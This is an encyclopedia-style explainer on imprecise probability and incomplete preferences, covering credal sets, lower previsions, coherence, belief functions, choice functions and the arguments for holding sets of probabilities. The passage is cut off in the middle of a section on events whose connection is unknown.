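# Imprecise probability and agents that cannot compare every pair of options

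## What does it mean to be unable to compare two options?

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical models of belief that drop probability theory's usual assumption that a rational agent assigns each event one exact probability. The most common of these models represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the ways the world could be. One option may be better than another under some distributions in the set and worse under others. The agent can then lack a preference between the two without considering them equally good. Standard decision theory rules this out by assumption, and much of the debate over imprecise probability is about whether it should.

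Decision theory starts from preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it holds A to be at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A when it holds A to be better, and it is indifferent when it holds the two to be equally good. Where outcomes are uncertain, theorists describe an option as a gamble f, which pays f(ω) if ω turns out to be the true state of the world. The payoffs are in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so each further unit is worth as much to the agent as the last. If p(ω) is the probability of state ω, the expected value of the gamble is

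E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

the sum over all states of probability times payoff. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option for which this number is highest.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, writes it as (x ≻ y) ∨ (y ≻ x) ∨ (x ∼ y), where ≻ stands for strict preference, ∼ for indifference and ∨ for "or". A precise agent, whose beliefs are a single distribution, meets this requirement automatically, because each gamble has one expected value and, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Transitivity, another standard axiom, requires that an agent that weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z. The classic representation theorems, which derive a probability and a utility function from an agent's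 preferences, assume both axioms.

### Indifference and indecision

An agent may lack a preference between two options because it has judged them equal or because it has reached no verdict. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), calls the first case indifference and the second indecision. He writes that indifference between two options is "born of a determination that they are equally preferable", while indecision is not.

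The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from indecision. If a person is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one makes them prefer it, but if they are undecided, they can remain so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the test with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved version of the legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and Raz thinks this conclusion is wrong.

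Raleigh argues that lacking a preference between two options does not always mean being indifferent between them. Let a⁺ be a slightly better version of a. Suppose an agent prefers neither a to b nor b to a, and prefers a⁺ to a but not to b. If it were indifferent between a and b, transitivity would require it to prefer a⁺ to b, which it does not. So none of the three relations in the completeness axiom holds between a and b, and completeness fails.

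Raleigh presents the argument in order to attack it. Someone who accepts completeness can start from the same judgments, infer that the agent must be indifferent between a and b because no other relation is left, and conclude that transitivity fails instead. The judgments and the two axioms cannot all hold, and the example alone gives no reason to drop one axiom rather than the other. Raleigh also mentions an empirical study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in cases like these.

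Other critics dispute how to interpret the judgments. Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would say only that she is uncertain which career is better. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". An agent that finds two careers on a par, or finds the comparison vague, still has no preference and has not judged them equally good. It is therefore undecided on Kaplan's distinction, and the disagreement is about what explains its indecision.

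### A coin of uncertain bias

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Its beliefs are then represented by the set of all probability distributions that give heads a probability in that range. The philosopher Isaac Levi calls such a set a credal set, and Bas van Fraassen calls it a representor. According to Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever holds for every member of the set holds for the agent. Every member gives heads a probability of at least 0.3, so the agent has a credence (a degree of belief) of at least 0.3 in heads. Some members make heads more likely than tails and others make it less likely, so there is no answer to which of the two the agent thinks is more likely.

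Gamble X pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Gamble Y pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads. For a given p, X has an expected value of 10p and Y of 10(1 − p). A gamble's lower expectation is its smallest expected value across the credal set, and its upper expectation is its largest. Statisticians also call these lower and upper previsions. X and Y both have a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 7.

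Under unanimity preference, an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. X has an expected value of 6 and Y of 4 when p = 0.6, and these values are reversed when p = 0.4. The agent therefore prefers neither gamble. It also does not consider them equally good, because their expected values are equal only when p = 0.5.

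We can add a bonus to X that the agent receives whichever way the coin falls, writing X + 1 when the bonus is 1. The table gives the expected value of the first gamble minus that of the second.

| Comparison | Lead at any p | Lead at p = 0.3 | Lead at p = 0.5 | Lead at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 20p − 10 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| X + 1 over Y | 20p − 9 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| X + 4 over Y | 20p − 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
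| X + 5 over Y | 20p − 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| X + 1 over X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A precise agent at p = 0.5 is indifferent at first, and any bonus to X makes it prefer X. The agent with the credal set remains undecided after a bonus of 1, because Y is still ahead by 3 at the bottom of the range. X leads across the whole range only if the bonus is above 4. A bonus of exactly 4 produces a tie at p = 0.3 and puts X ahead at every other value. Kaplan's definition, which Piper sets out in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, would count that as a preference, since it requires only that no member of the set favour Y and that some member favour X + 4.

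The last row of the table shows that an agent can prefer one option to another even when their ranges of expected value overlap. The expected value of X + 1 runs from 4 to 8 and that of X from 3 to 7, but the agent prefers X + 1 because it is better by 1 whatever p is. Lower and upper expectations leave out how the values of two gambles change together as p changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against treating such summaries as a full description of the agent's beliefs.

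The agent in this model can still be indifferent between some options. If it knows that another coin is fair, a bet that pays 10 if that coin lands heads is worth 5 under every distribution, so the agent is indifferent between the bet and a sure 5. If the sure payment rises to 5.01, the agent prefers it to the bet. By contrast, the agent is undecided between X and a sure 5, and it prefers the sure payment to X only once that payment exceeds 7.

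The coin example is also relevant to Raleigh's objection. If one gamble beats another at every p, and the other equals a third at every p, then the first beats the third at every p. So unanimity preference satisfies the form of transitivity that the small-improvement argument needs, but violates completeness. An agent can therefore make all the judgments in Raz's example without having intransitive preferences, though whether a rational agent ought to have such preferences is a separate question.

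### Unsettled beliefs and conflicting values

The agent facing the coin knows exactly what it wants but has no settled view of how likely it is to get it. Raz's chooser might know everything about both careers and still be undecided, because some of the things she cares about favour one career and some favour the other.

The two kinds of indecision can have the same arithmetic. Suppose the legal career scores 10 for security and 0 for artistry, the musical career scores the reverse, and the weight w on security can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The careers then compare exactly as X and Y do, with w in place of p. But w is not a probability. The agent could learn a good deal about p by watching the coin land a thousand times, but learning more facts about the careers, such as what pensions lawyers get, may not help anyone decide how much security should count against artistry.

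Theorists use a credal set to model unsettled beliefs and a set of utility functions to model conflicting values. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok study preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They show that a set of utility functions can represent these preferences even when they are incomplete, as long as they satisfy the other standard axioms and the space of prizes meets a technical condition. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, allows for both unsettled beliefs and conflicting values. He uses a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, and pairs every probability with every utility. In the coin example, the payoffs are already in utility, so all of the agent's indecision comes from its beliefs.

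### Poorly measured beliefs and indeterminate beliefs

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 can mean different things, and Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that Bayesians often confuse them. On one reading, the agent has an exact probability for heads, such as 0.46, that nobody has determined. Questions and observed bets measure it only roughly, and the agent may not know it either. The set of distributions is then a list of hypotheses about that one number. Levi calls this the "black box" reading, after a metaphor of the statistician I. J. Good, and calls beliefs of this kind imprecise.

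Alternatively, there may be no hidden number. The agent regards every distribution in the set as permissible for calculating expected values, and may be fully aware that it does. Levi calls such beliefs indeterminate, and they are the ones that interest him. His terminology has not caught on, and "imprecise probability" now commonly covers both cases.

The difference affects what an agent commits itself to when it chooses. Suppose it takes Y over X + 3. If it has a single probability p, this makes sense only when p is at most 0.35, since only then is 10(1 − p) at least as large as 10p + 3. It must use the same probability in other choices, so X is worth at most 3.5 to it, and it should take a sure 4 over X. An agent with indeterminate beliefs is not committed to this, because one permissible distribution supports Y over X + 3, another supports X over a sure 4, and Levi sees no obligation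 to optimise against the same distribution in both problems.

He allows this freedom only when the agent considers the problems separately, and the calculation supports that restriction. If the agent faces the two problems as a package, taking Y and X together brings a certain 10. Y with the sure 4 is worth more than 10 whenever p is below 0.4, and X + 3 with the sure 4 is worth more than 10 whenever p is above 0.3. So at every p in the range, at least one of these two combinations is better than taking Y and X.

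Levi argues that even superhuman agents should not always have exact probabilities, because on some evidence an exact number would be arbitrary. He admits that people compute badly and know themselves imperfectly, but he does not base his argument on these limits, because they can make people fall short of any standard of rationality, and his claim is about the standard itself.

### Whether every choice reveals a preference

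Raleigh notes that economists commonly equate preference with choice. On this behaviourist view, there can seem to be no real difference between indifference and indecision. An agent forced to choose between X and Y will take one of them, and an observer can record that it weakly prefers the one it took. Completeness is then hardly an assumption, since the agent always does something.

James Joyce replies, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that behaviour reveals what an agent wants only on some occasions. Someone who orders tripe after misreading the menu, for example, has not revealed a taste for it. Identifying the occasions when behaviour does reveal what an agent wants requires further facts about the agent's state of mind. Joyce adds that people explain choices by citing preferences, and that a behaviourist cannot make sense of this, because a preference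 that is nothing more than the choice cannot explain it. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise Bayesianism, makes a parallel point about belief, that the estimate someone gives when forced to name a number need not be what that person believes.

The encyclopedia's entry also answers the behaviourist by pointing out that the small-improvement test is itself a test of behaviour. This answer seems weaker than Joyce's. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over X + 1 on another, and always chooses X + 1 over X. A behaviourist who reads each choice as a preference has found a cycle. He can explain it by intransitive preferences or a change of mind, and both explanations are compatible with complete preferences. Choices alone can show that an agent lacks stable preferences that are both complete and transitive. To conclude that the agent is undecided, an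 observer also needs grounds for thinking that its preferences are transitive and have not changed, and those grounds are likely to include the facts about its mind that Joyce was referring to.

### History

Doubts about completeness arose separately in the study of probability and in the study of preference. John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in magnitude (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*), and B. O. Koopman took up related ideas in 1940. In the study of preference, Leonard Savage hinted at the small-improvement argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory without assuming that an agent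 can compare every pair of options. Two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and gave stronger conditions under which it holds. Levi began his defence of indeterminate beliefs with *On Indeterminate Probabilities* in 1974. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought together and extended the scattered mathematics, and is largely responsible for the popularity of the name "imprecise probability".

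## Which mathematical models are called imprecise probability?

A credal set is only one of the models that theorists call imprecise probability. Others describe an agent by a probability interval for each event, by the prices at which it would trade gambles, or by a list of the gambles it would accept. Walley interpreted these models in terms of betting, which gives a way to check whether an agent's beliefs are consistent and to compare how much the models can express.

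### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Bruno de Finetti treated an agent's degrees of belief as a summary of its attitudes to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains that he in effect assumed that an agent unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Every gamble then has a single fair price, and the fair prices of bets on events behave like ordinary probabilities. C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Peter Williams developed a theory without it in 1975. According to *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), Williams's work went largely unnoticed until Walley built on it.

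In Walley's theory, an agent has two prices for a gamble. The lower expectation is the highest price it will pay, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it will sell. The agent will neither buy nor sell at prices between the two. In the coin example, the agent will buy X, the gamble that pays 10 on heads, for anything below 3 and sell it for anything above 7, but it will do neither at 5.

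Paying a price μ for a gamble f amounts to accepting the gamble f − μ. Writing L(f) for the lower expectation and U(f) for the upper, we have

L(f) = sup {μ : the agent accepts f − μ},
U(f) = inf {μ : the agent accepts μ − f}.

"Sup" and "inf" mark the limits of the acceptable prices, and the agent may or may not trade at exactly those limits. Selling f is the same as buying −f, so U(f) = −L(−f), and theorists usually work with lower expectations alone. When f is a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, L(f) is the event's lower probability.

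Bookmakers and financial traders also set different buying and selling prices. Seamus Bradley observes in a 2019 book chapter that they do so partly to make a profit, but that there is evidence the gap also depends on how uncertain they are about an asset's future.

Jon Williamson objects that the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices may not be evidence of what it believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that an agent might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, and we could not learn from this how likely it thinks anything is. We would learn at least something from a single price at which it would take either side, although an agent forced to name a price may not name one that matches its beliefs. Williamson seems right that a wide gap can come from caution as well as from unsettled belief, but this is mainly a problem for someone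 trying to measure beliefs by watching trades. Walley also thinks that most models capture only some of an agent's dispositions to bet, so an agent with a stated buying price of 3 might still be willing to pay 4.

### Sure loss, natural extension and incoherence

In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda derives the consistency conditions on prices from three assumptions. An agent should not accept a transaction that loses whatever happens. If it accepts one transaction, it should accept any other that pays more in every state. If it accepts several transactions, it should also accept them together, in any positive amounts.

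The last assumption is plausible only if each further unit of payoff is worth as much as the one before. Money behaves this way only when the stakes are small compared with what a person has, which Miranda illustrates with a game-show contestant who has already won 50,000 euros. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) develops a version of the theory that does not assume a linear utility scale.

Suppose that exactly one of three states, a, b and c, is actual, and that a bet on a set of states pays 1 if the set contains the actual state. An agent is willing to pay 0.7 for each of the bets on {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. The table shows what the agent gains or loses.

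| Bet bought at 0.7 | If a | If b | If c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| {b, c} | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {a, c} | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The bets cost 2.1 together. Every state belongs to exactly two of the three sets, so the bets return 2 and the agent loses 0.1 in every state. An agent's prices avoid sure loss if no combination of bets bought at those prices guarantees a loss. With finitely many states, this means that for any priced gambles f₁, …, fₙ, repeats allowed, the sum of fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ) is at least 0 in some state ω.

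A simpler condition, superadditivity, does not rule out a certain loss. It requires that when two events cannot both happen, the lower probability that one or the other happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities. Any two of the sets in the table share a state, so the condition does not apply to them. An agent that pays 0.7 for a bet on each of these sets and nothing for a bet on a single state satisfies superadditivity but is certain to lose money.

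Suppose instead that the agent gives only two prices, 0.6 for {a, b} and 0.6 for {b, c}. These prices avoid sure loss. Buying both bets costs 1.2 and returns 2 if b is the true state and 1 otherwise, so the net result is 0.8 in b and −0.2 in a and c. Buying a bet on b for 0.2 gives the same net result in every state, so an agent that accepts both bets should be willing to pay at least 0.2 for a bet on b.

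Walley calls the full set of such consequences the natural extension of the agent's prices. It assigns each gamble the highest price that the agent's existing commitments support. The natural extension of the two prices above gives b a lower probability of exactly 0.2, because the distribution that assigns 0.4 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.4 to c is compatible with both prices.

The same method works for gambles with several payoffs. Miranda's contestant draws a ball from an urn and will pay up to 4,000 euros for a prize worth nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black. A fifth of that deal changes his wealth by −800, 200 or 1,000. A second prize pays 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 on the same colours, so buying it for 2,800 changes his wealth by −800, 200 or 1,200. The second purchase is at least as good for every colour, so he should be willing to buy the second prize at that price.

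Finally, suppose that the agent with the two prices of 0.6 states 0.1 as its highest price for b. The three prices do not expose it to a sure loss, since all the bets pay if b is actual. An agent's prices are coherent when no combination of the transactions it accepts supports a higher price for a gamble than the one it has stated. These prices are incoherent, because the agent refuses to pay 0.2 for b but accepts two bets that together amount to buying b for 0.2. The natural extension corrects this by raising the price of b to 0.2. It cannot correct prices that incur a sure loss, because the agent has to lower at least one of those.

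When an agent has a price for every gamble, coherence comes down to three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for any positive number λ.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The third condition is an inequality because gambles can hedge one another. The agent facing the coin will pay at most 3 for X or Y alone, but it will pay any price below 10 for both together, because the pair is certain to return 10. For a precise agent, the third condition is an equality.

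Miranda reports Walley's own view that coherence may be too weak to characterise rationality fully. For example, an agent can be coherent even if it will pay nothing for any bet on the coin, however many times it has seen the coin tossed.

### The envelope theorem

Coherent prices and credal sets are two descriptions of the same thing. Given an agent's lower expectations, collect every distribution p under which each priced gamble is worth at least its price:

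M = {p : E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every priced gamble f}.

According to the envelope theorem, the prices are coherent exactly when M is non-empty and each L(f) is the smallest expected value of f across M. If the agent has prices for all gambles, each coherent lower expectation corresponds to exactly one non-empty, closed, convex credal set, and vice versa. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if it includes every weighted average of its members.

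The theorem explains the results for the states a, b and c. No distribution gives {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} a probability of 0.7 each, because the three probabilities must add up to 2. M is then empty, and the agent faces a sure loss. The two prices of 0.6 rule out any distribution that gives a or c more than 0.4. The remaining distributions form a four-sided region with corners (0, 1, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), where each triple lists the probabilities of a, b and c. The lower expectation of any gamble is its smallest expected value at these corners. For a bet on b it is 0.2, so a stated price of 0.1 is too low to match the set.

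According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's appendix, this theorem has less demanding assumptions than de Finetti's argument that an agent must have probabilistic beliefs to avoid a sure loss, since it does not assume a single fair price for every gamble. But its conclusion is also weaker, because different credal sets can produce the same buying and selling prices, whereas a complete list of fair prices determines one probability distribution. For example, an agent whose set contains only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 buys X below 3 and sells it above 7, just like the agent whose set also contains every value in between.

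The theorem is also compatible with both of Levi's readings of a credal set, because an agent with a hidden exact distribution can have the same prices as an agent without one.

### From probability intervals to choice functions

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, arranges the main models in order of generality and uses small examples to show what the less general ones leave out. He omits probability intervals, which are among the simplest models, and choice functions, which are more general than any model on his list.

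**Probability intervals** set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. They cannot always express what an agent knows about groups of states. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two judges will award a prize. The first judge would pick Ann or Bob, the second would pick Carol or Dan, and the agent knows nothing else about whom they would pick. Each person's probability of winning is then anywhere from 0 to 1/2, but the probability that Ann or Bob wins is exactly 1/2. The four intervals do not capture this, because they also allow a distribution that gives Ann and Bob 1/2 each and Carol and Dan 0.

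**Belief functions**, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, can express it. In the example, half the weight of evidence goes to the pair {Ann, Bob} and half to {Carol, Dan}, and neither half is divided within its pair. The belief in an event A, written bel(A), is the total weight on sets that lie wholly inside A, so the belief that Ann wins is 0 and the belief that Ann or Bob wins is 1/2. Followers of this approach interpret bel(A) as the degree to which the evidence supports A, and they combine separate bodies of evidence by their own rule. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, every belief function is also the lower envelope of some set of probabilities.

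**Coherent lower probabilities** include belief functions as a special case. Every belief function satisfies a condition called 2-monotonicity:

L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B).

Walley's counterexample uses two fair coin tosses. Someone may have arranged for the second to match the first or to differ from it, and the agent knows nothing about how the tosses are related. The lower probability of heads is 1/2 on each toss. The lower probability of two heads is 0, because the tosses may always differ, and the lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, because they may always match. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1/2 and the right side is 1. These lower probabilities are coherent, but no belief function can represent them. In Walley's experience, most of the lower probabilities that occur in applications also fail the condition.

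This failure affects calculations of expected value. For a single distribution, the expected number of heads is the probability of at least one head plus the probability of two heads. Adding the lower probabilities instead gives 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, and adding the upper ones gives 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. But both tosses are fair, so the expected number of heads is exactly 1 under every distribution in the set. This method, called the Choquet integral, gives coherent results only for 2-monotone lower probabilities.

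**Lower expectations** can express comparisons between events, which lower probabilities cannot. Walley considers someone who makes three judgements about a football team's next game: the team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements give a win a probability from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2 and a loss from 0 to 1/3. These bounds alone also allow a distribution with 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which contradicts the second judgement.

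The lost information changes the value of gambles. For example, a gamble that pays 1 on a win, costs 1 on a draw and pays nothing on a loss has a lower expectation of 0 under the three judgements and −1/6 under the bounds alone. This problem doesn't arise for a precise agent, because the probabilities of events determine the expected value of every gamble. Walley notes that the lower probabilities in this example are not a belief function, so intervals are not strictly more general than belief functions, or vice versa.

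By the envelope theorem, lower expectations are exactly as expressive as closed, convex credal sets. **Sets of desirable gambles**, which list the gambles an agent accepts, are more expressive. Such a set is coherent if it includes every gamble that might gain and cannot lose, excludes every gamble that might lose and cannot gain, and includes all positive multiples of its gambles and the sum of any two of them. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when X − Y is in the set.

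The extra information concerns borderline cases, such as the choice between X + 4 and Y, which tie only at p = 0.3. The lower expectation of the difference is 0, which alone does not settle whether the agent prefers X + 4 or merely considers it at least as good. A list of desirable gambles settles this by including or leaving out X + 4 − Y. Credal sets correspond to one special kind of list, made up of what *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* calls strictly desirable gambles.

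Borderline gambles also matter when the agent learns something it had given probability zero. In the example of the two tosses, the second toss always differs from the first under one distribution. If the agent learns that the tosses matched, its earlier lower expectations allow its new lower probability of two heads to be anything from 0 to 1/2. A list of desirable gambles determines a single answer, because it records which bets the agent would accept if the tosses matched. Walley thinks lower expectations are adequate for most applications in which utilities are known, but he recommends desirable gambles, or the corresponding partial preference orderings, for a general theory.

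**Choice functions** drop the assumption, shared by all of these models, that pairwise comparisons are enough to describe an agent. A choice function takes any finite set of options and returns those the agent does not reject. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) credits the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld with insisting that imprecise probability needs such a model. In *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), the basic judgement is that a set contains at least one desirable option, and the agent need not know which one.

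For example, suppose the agent's credal set contains only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, perhaps because it knows that the coin has one of these two biases. It can choose X, Y or a sure 6. X is worth 3 and Y is worth 7 when p = 0.3, and these values are reversed when p = 0.7. Under each distribution, one of the gambles is worth more than the sure 6, but neither is worth more under both. The agent can therefore judge that at least one of X − 6 and Y − 6 is desirable without judging either one in particular to be desirable. A set of desirable gambles cannot record this judgment. According to *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019), a set of pairwise models can represent any coherent choice function, much as a set of distributions represents an agent without exact probabilities.

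### The dispute over convexity

Levi requires credal sets to be convex. He argues that if an agent is in conflict between two distributions, their weighted averages "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and that an agent that suspends judgement should not rule out such resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's historical appendix finds the argument incomplete. Levi cites theorems that favour averaging when values conflict, but he does not clearly explain why averages, and only averages, should count as resolutions of a conflict between probabilities.

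The main objection to averaging is that it can lose a judgement that both distributions share. Suppose a coin is tossed twice. One distribution gives heads a probability of 1/3 on each toss, the other gives it 2/3, and both treat the tosses as independent. The probability of two heads is then 1/9 under the first and 4/9 under the second. An even mixture gives two heads a probability of 5/18, the average of the two. But it gives heads on each toss a probability of 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws the example from work by Kyburg and Pittarelli and by Cozman, uses it to argue against averaging the opinions of a group. If every member considers two events independent, the group presumably should too.

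How much the example shows depends on what the distributions represent. Under the mixture, the probability of heads on the second toss rises from 1/2 to 5/9 after the first toss lands heads. This is reasonable for someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have either bias, since a first head is evidence for the higher one. But if the distributions are two hypotheses about the coin's physical chances, the mixture is not a third hypothesis of the same kind, because no coin with a fixed bias and independent tosses behaves this way. The mixture is also not a natural compromise between two people who agree that the result of one toss should not change the probability of heads on the other.

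Walley thinks it makes little practical difference whether a credal set is convex. A credal set and its convex hull, which adds all mixtures of the set's distributions, produce the same prices and the same preferences between any two gambles. A gamble's expected value under a mixture always lies between its expected values under the distributions being mixed, and if one gamble has a higher expected value than another under each of those distributions, it also does under the mixture. Walley limits the claim to behaviour generated by a single credal set and accepts that convexity can matter when an agent combines several sets. Miranda takes the same view of convexity but refers readers to critics who question it in decision-making.

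The choice between X, Y and a sure 6 shows that Walley's limit is not strict enough. With only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 in the set, the sure 6 is never the best option. Adding their mixtures includes p = 0.5, where X and Y are each worth 5 and the sure 6 is best. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) lists E-admissibility among the rules that yield coherent choice functions. This rule permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, so an agent following it may take the sure 6 if its credal set is convex, but not if the set contains only the two original distributions. Assuming convexity is therefore harmless when an agent's beliefs are used only to set prices and compare pairs of options, but it can change what the agent may choose from three or more.

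## What reasons are there to hold a set of probabilities instead of one?

A set of distributions can express things that a single distribution cannot, but this does not show that a rational agent should ever have beliefs that only a set can express. The main arguments that it should concern how much evidence the agent has, what it should believe when it has none, events whose relationship is unknown, and groups whose members disagree. Defenders of precise probabilities have a reply to each. Both sides also cite experiments that test whether people choose as if they had a single distribution.

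### The amount of evidence

Suppose an agent has tossed one coin a hundred times and seen fifty heads, and knows nothing about a second coin. A precise agent will typically give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of either coin, relying on the record of tosses for the first and on having no reason to favour either side for the second. James Joyce argued in 2005 that giving both the same probability leaves out the difference between the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one hypothesis over another, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. Keynes had the same idea in 1921, writing that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in either case gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". An agent with a credal set can represent the difference by giving heads a narrow range around 0.5 for the tested coin and the whole range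 from 0 to 1 for the other.

A precise agent can also represent the difference in evidence between the two coins, through what Brian Skyrms calls resilience, meaning how little a probability moves when new evidence comes in. Suppose the agent starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the untested coin this is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. For the tested coin, with 50 heads in 100 tosses, it is 51/102, which is also 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 52/103, or about 0.505.

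The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that resilience captures the difference but objects that it cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin. The two bets have the same expected value, and an agent that gave extra weight to resilient probabilities would depart from expected utility theory about as much as an agent with a credal set. The objection is a problem for the precise view only if the preference is reasonable, and a precise agent can deny that it is.

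It is also unclear which feature of a credal set is supposed to measure the weight of evidence. Walley tentatively suggests the width of the interval. But suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The agent now has a good deal of evidence but still has a wide interval, because the evidence conflicts. Dilation is a further problem for this measure, because the agent's interval widens whichever way an observation turns out, even though the agent has gained evidence.

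Joyce holds that imprecise beliefs are sometimes required, because an agent's beliefs should be no sharper than its evidence justifies. Mahtani contrasts this with the view that they are merely permitted. If an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, Joyce says its beliefs must cover that whole range. But if it also knows that the coin came from a bag in which every coin was paired with one of the opposite bias, he says it may believe heads to degree exactly 0.5, because the pairing is evidence of symmetry. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise degree of belief, and that people may fall short of it only because their ability to calculate is limited. The encyclopedia replies that she has shown only that some imprecision comes from complexity, which leaves open whether evidence itself can require imprecision.

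### Suspending judgement

Someone with no evidence about a proposition might want to suspend judgement and decline to bet on it. A precise agent cannot do this fully, because it has a single fair price for every bet and so finds at least one side acceptable at any odds. Franz Huber makes a related point with a measure of how silent the evidence is on a proposition A:

I(A) = 1 − (L(A) + L(not A)),

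where L is the lower probability. For a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7, this comes to 0.4. For a precise agent it is always 0, as if the evidence were never silent on anything.

People who defend using a single probability usually respond that a probability of 0.5 already expresses suspended judgement about whether a coin will land heads. E. T. Jaynes and Jon Williamson generalise this by recommending the distribution with the greatest entropy among those compatible with the evidence. The entropy, −Σ p(ω) log p(ω), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the states. With no evidence, this rule makes every state equally likely.

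However, the result depends on how we describe the states. Jake Chandler (2014) uses this to argue against precise probabilities. We can illustrate the argument with a quantity X that an agent knows only to be between 1 and 2. Suspending judgement about X seems to require treating intervals of equal length alike. The agent must then use a uniform distribution, which gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that X is below 1.5. Now let Y = 1/X, which is between 1/2 and 1. Y describes the same quantity, so the agent should suspend judgement about it as well. But X is below 1.5 exactly when Y is above 2/3, and a uniform distribution over Y gives this a probability of (1 − 2/3)/(1 − 1/2) = 2/3, so the agent would have to give the same event two different probabilities, which is impossible.

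Some variables in climate models are related in this way. The time ice spends in a cloud varies inversely with the rate at which it falls, and either number describes essentially the same process. Using the set of all distributions over X avoids the conflict, because every interval shorter than the full range then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, whether we measure in X or in Y.

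Williamson replies that our choice of language encodes some of our evidence, so an agent may have reason to spread its probability evenly over one variable rather than the other. This reply may work when scientists have long found one variable more useful, but it is hard to see what would favour fall rate over residence time. The reply is even less promising in Adam Elga's example, where a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. The maximum-entropy answer depends on how finely we sort the other things a bag might contain.

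Subjectivists in the tradition of de Finetti reply more simply that an agent may adopt any consistent probabilities that fit its evidence, so it never needs to suspend judgement. They must then give up the hope that evidence, or the lack of it, determines the right number. The imprecise alternative has a drawback too, because an agent that holds every distribution over X will pay nothing for a bet that wins whenever X is above 1.01, which seems too cautious.

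### Events whose connection is unknown

Rolf Haenni and colleagues point out that ranges of probability can arise even when an agent has exact probabilities to start with. If it knows the probabilities of A and B but not how the two events are related, all it can say about both happening is that

max{0, p(A) + p(B) − 1} ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min{p(A), p(B)}.

The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than either one does. The lower bound holds because events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 have to overlap.

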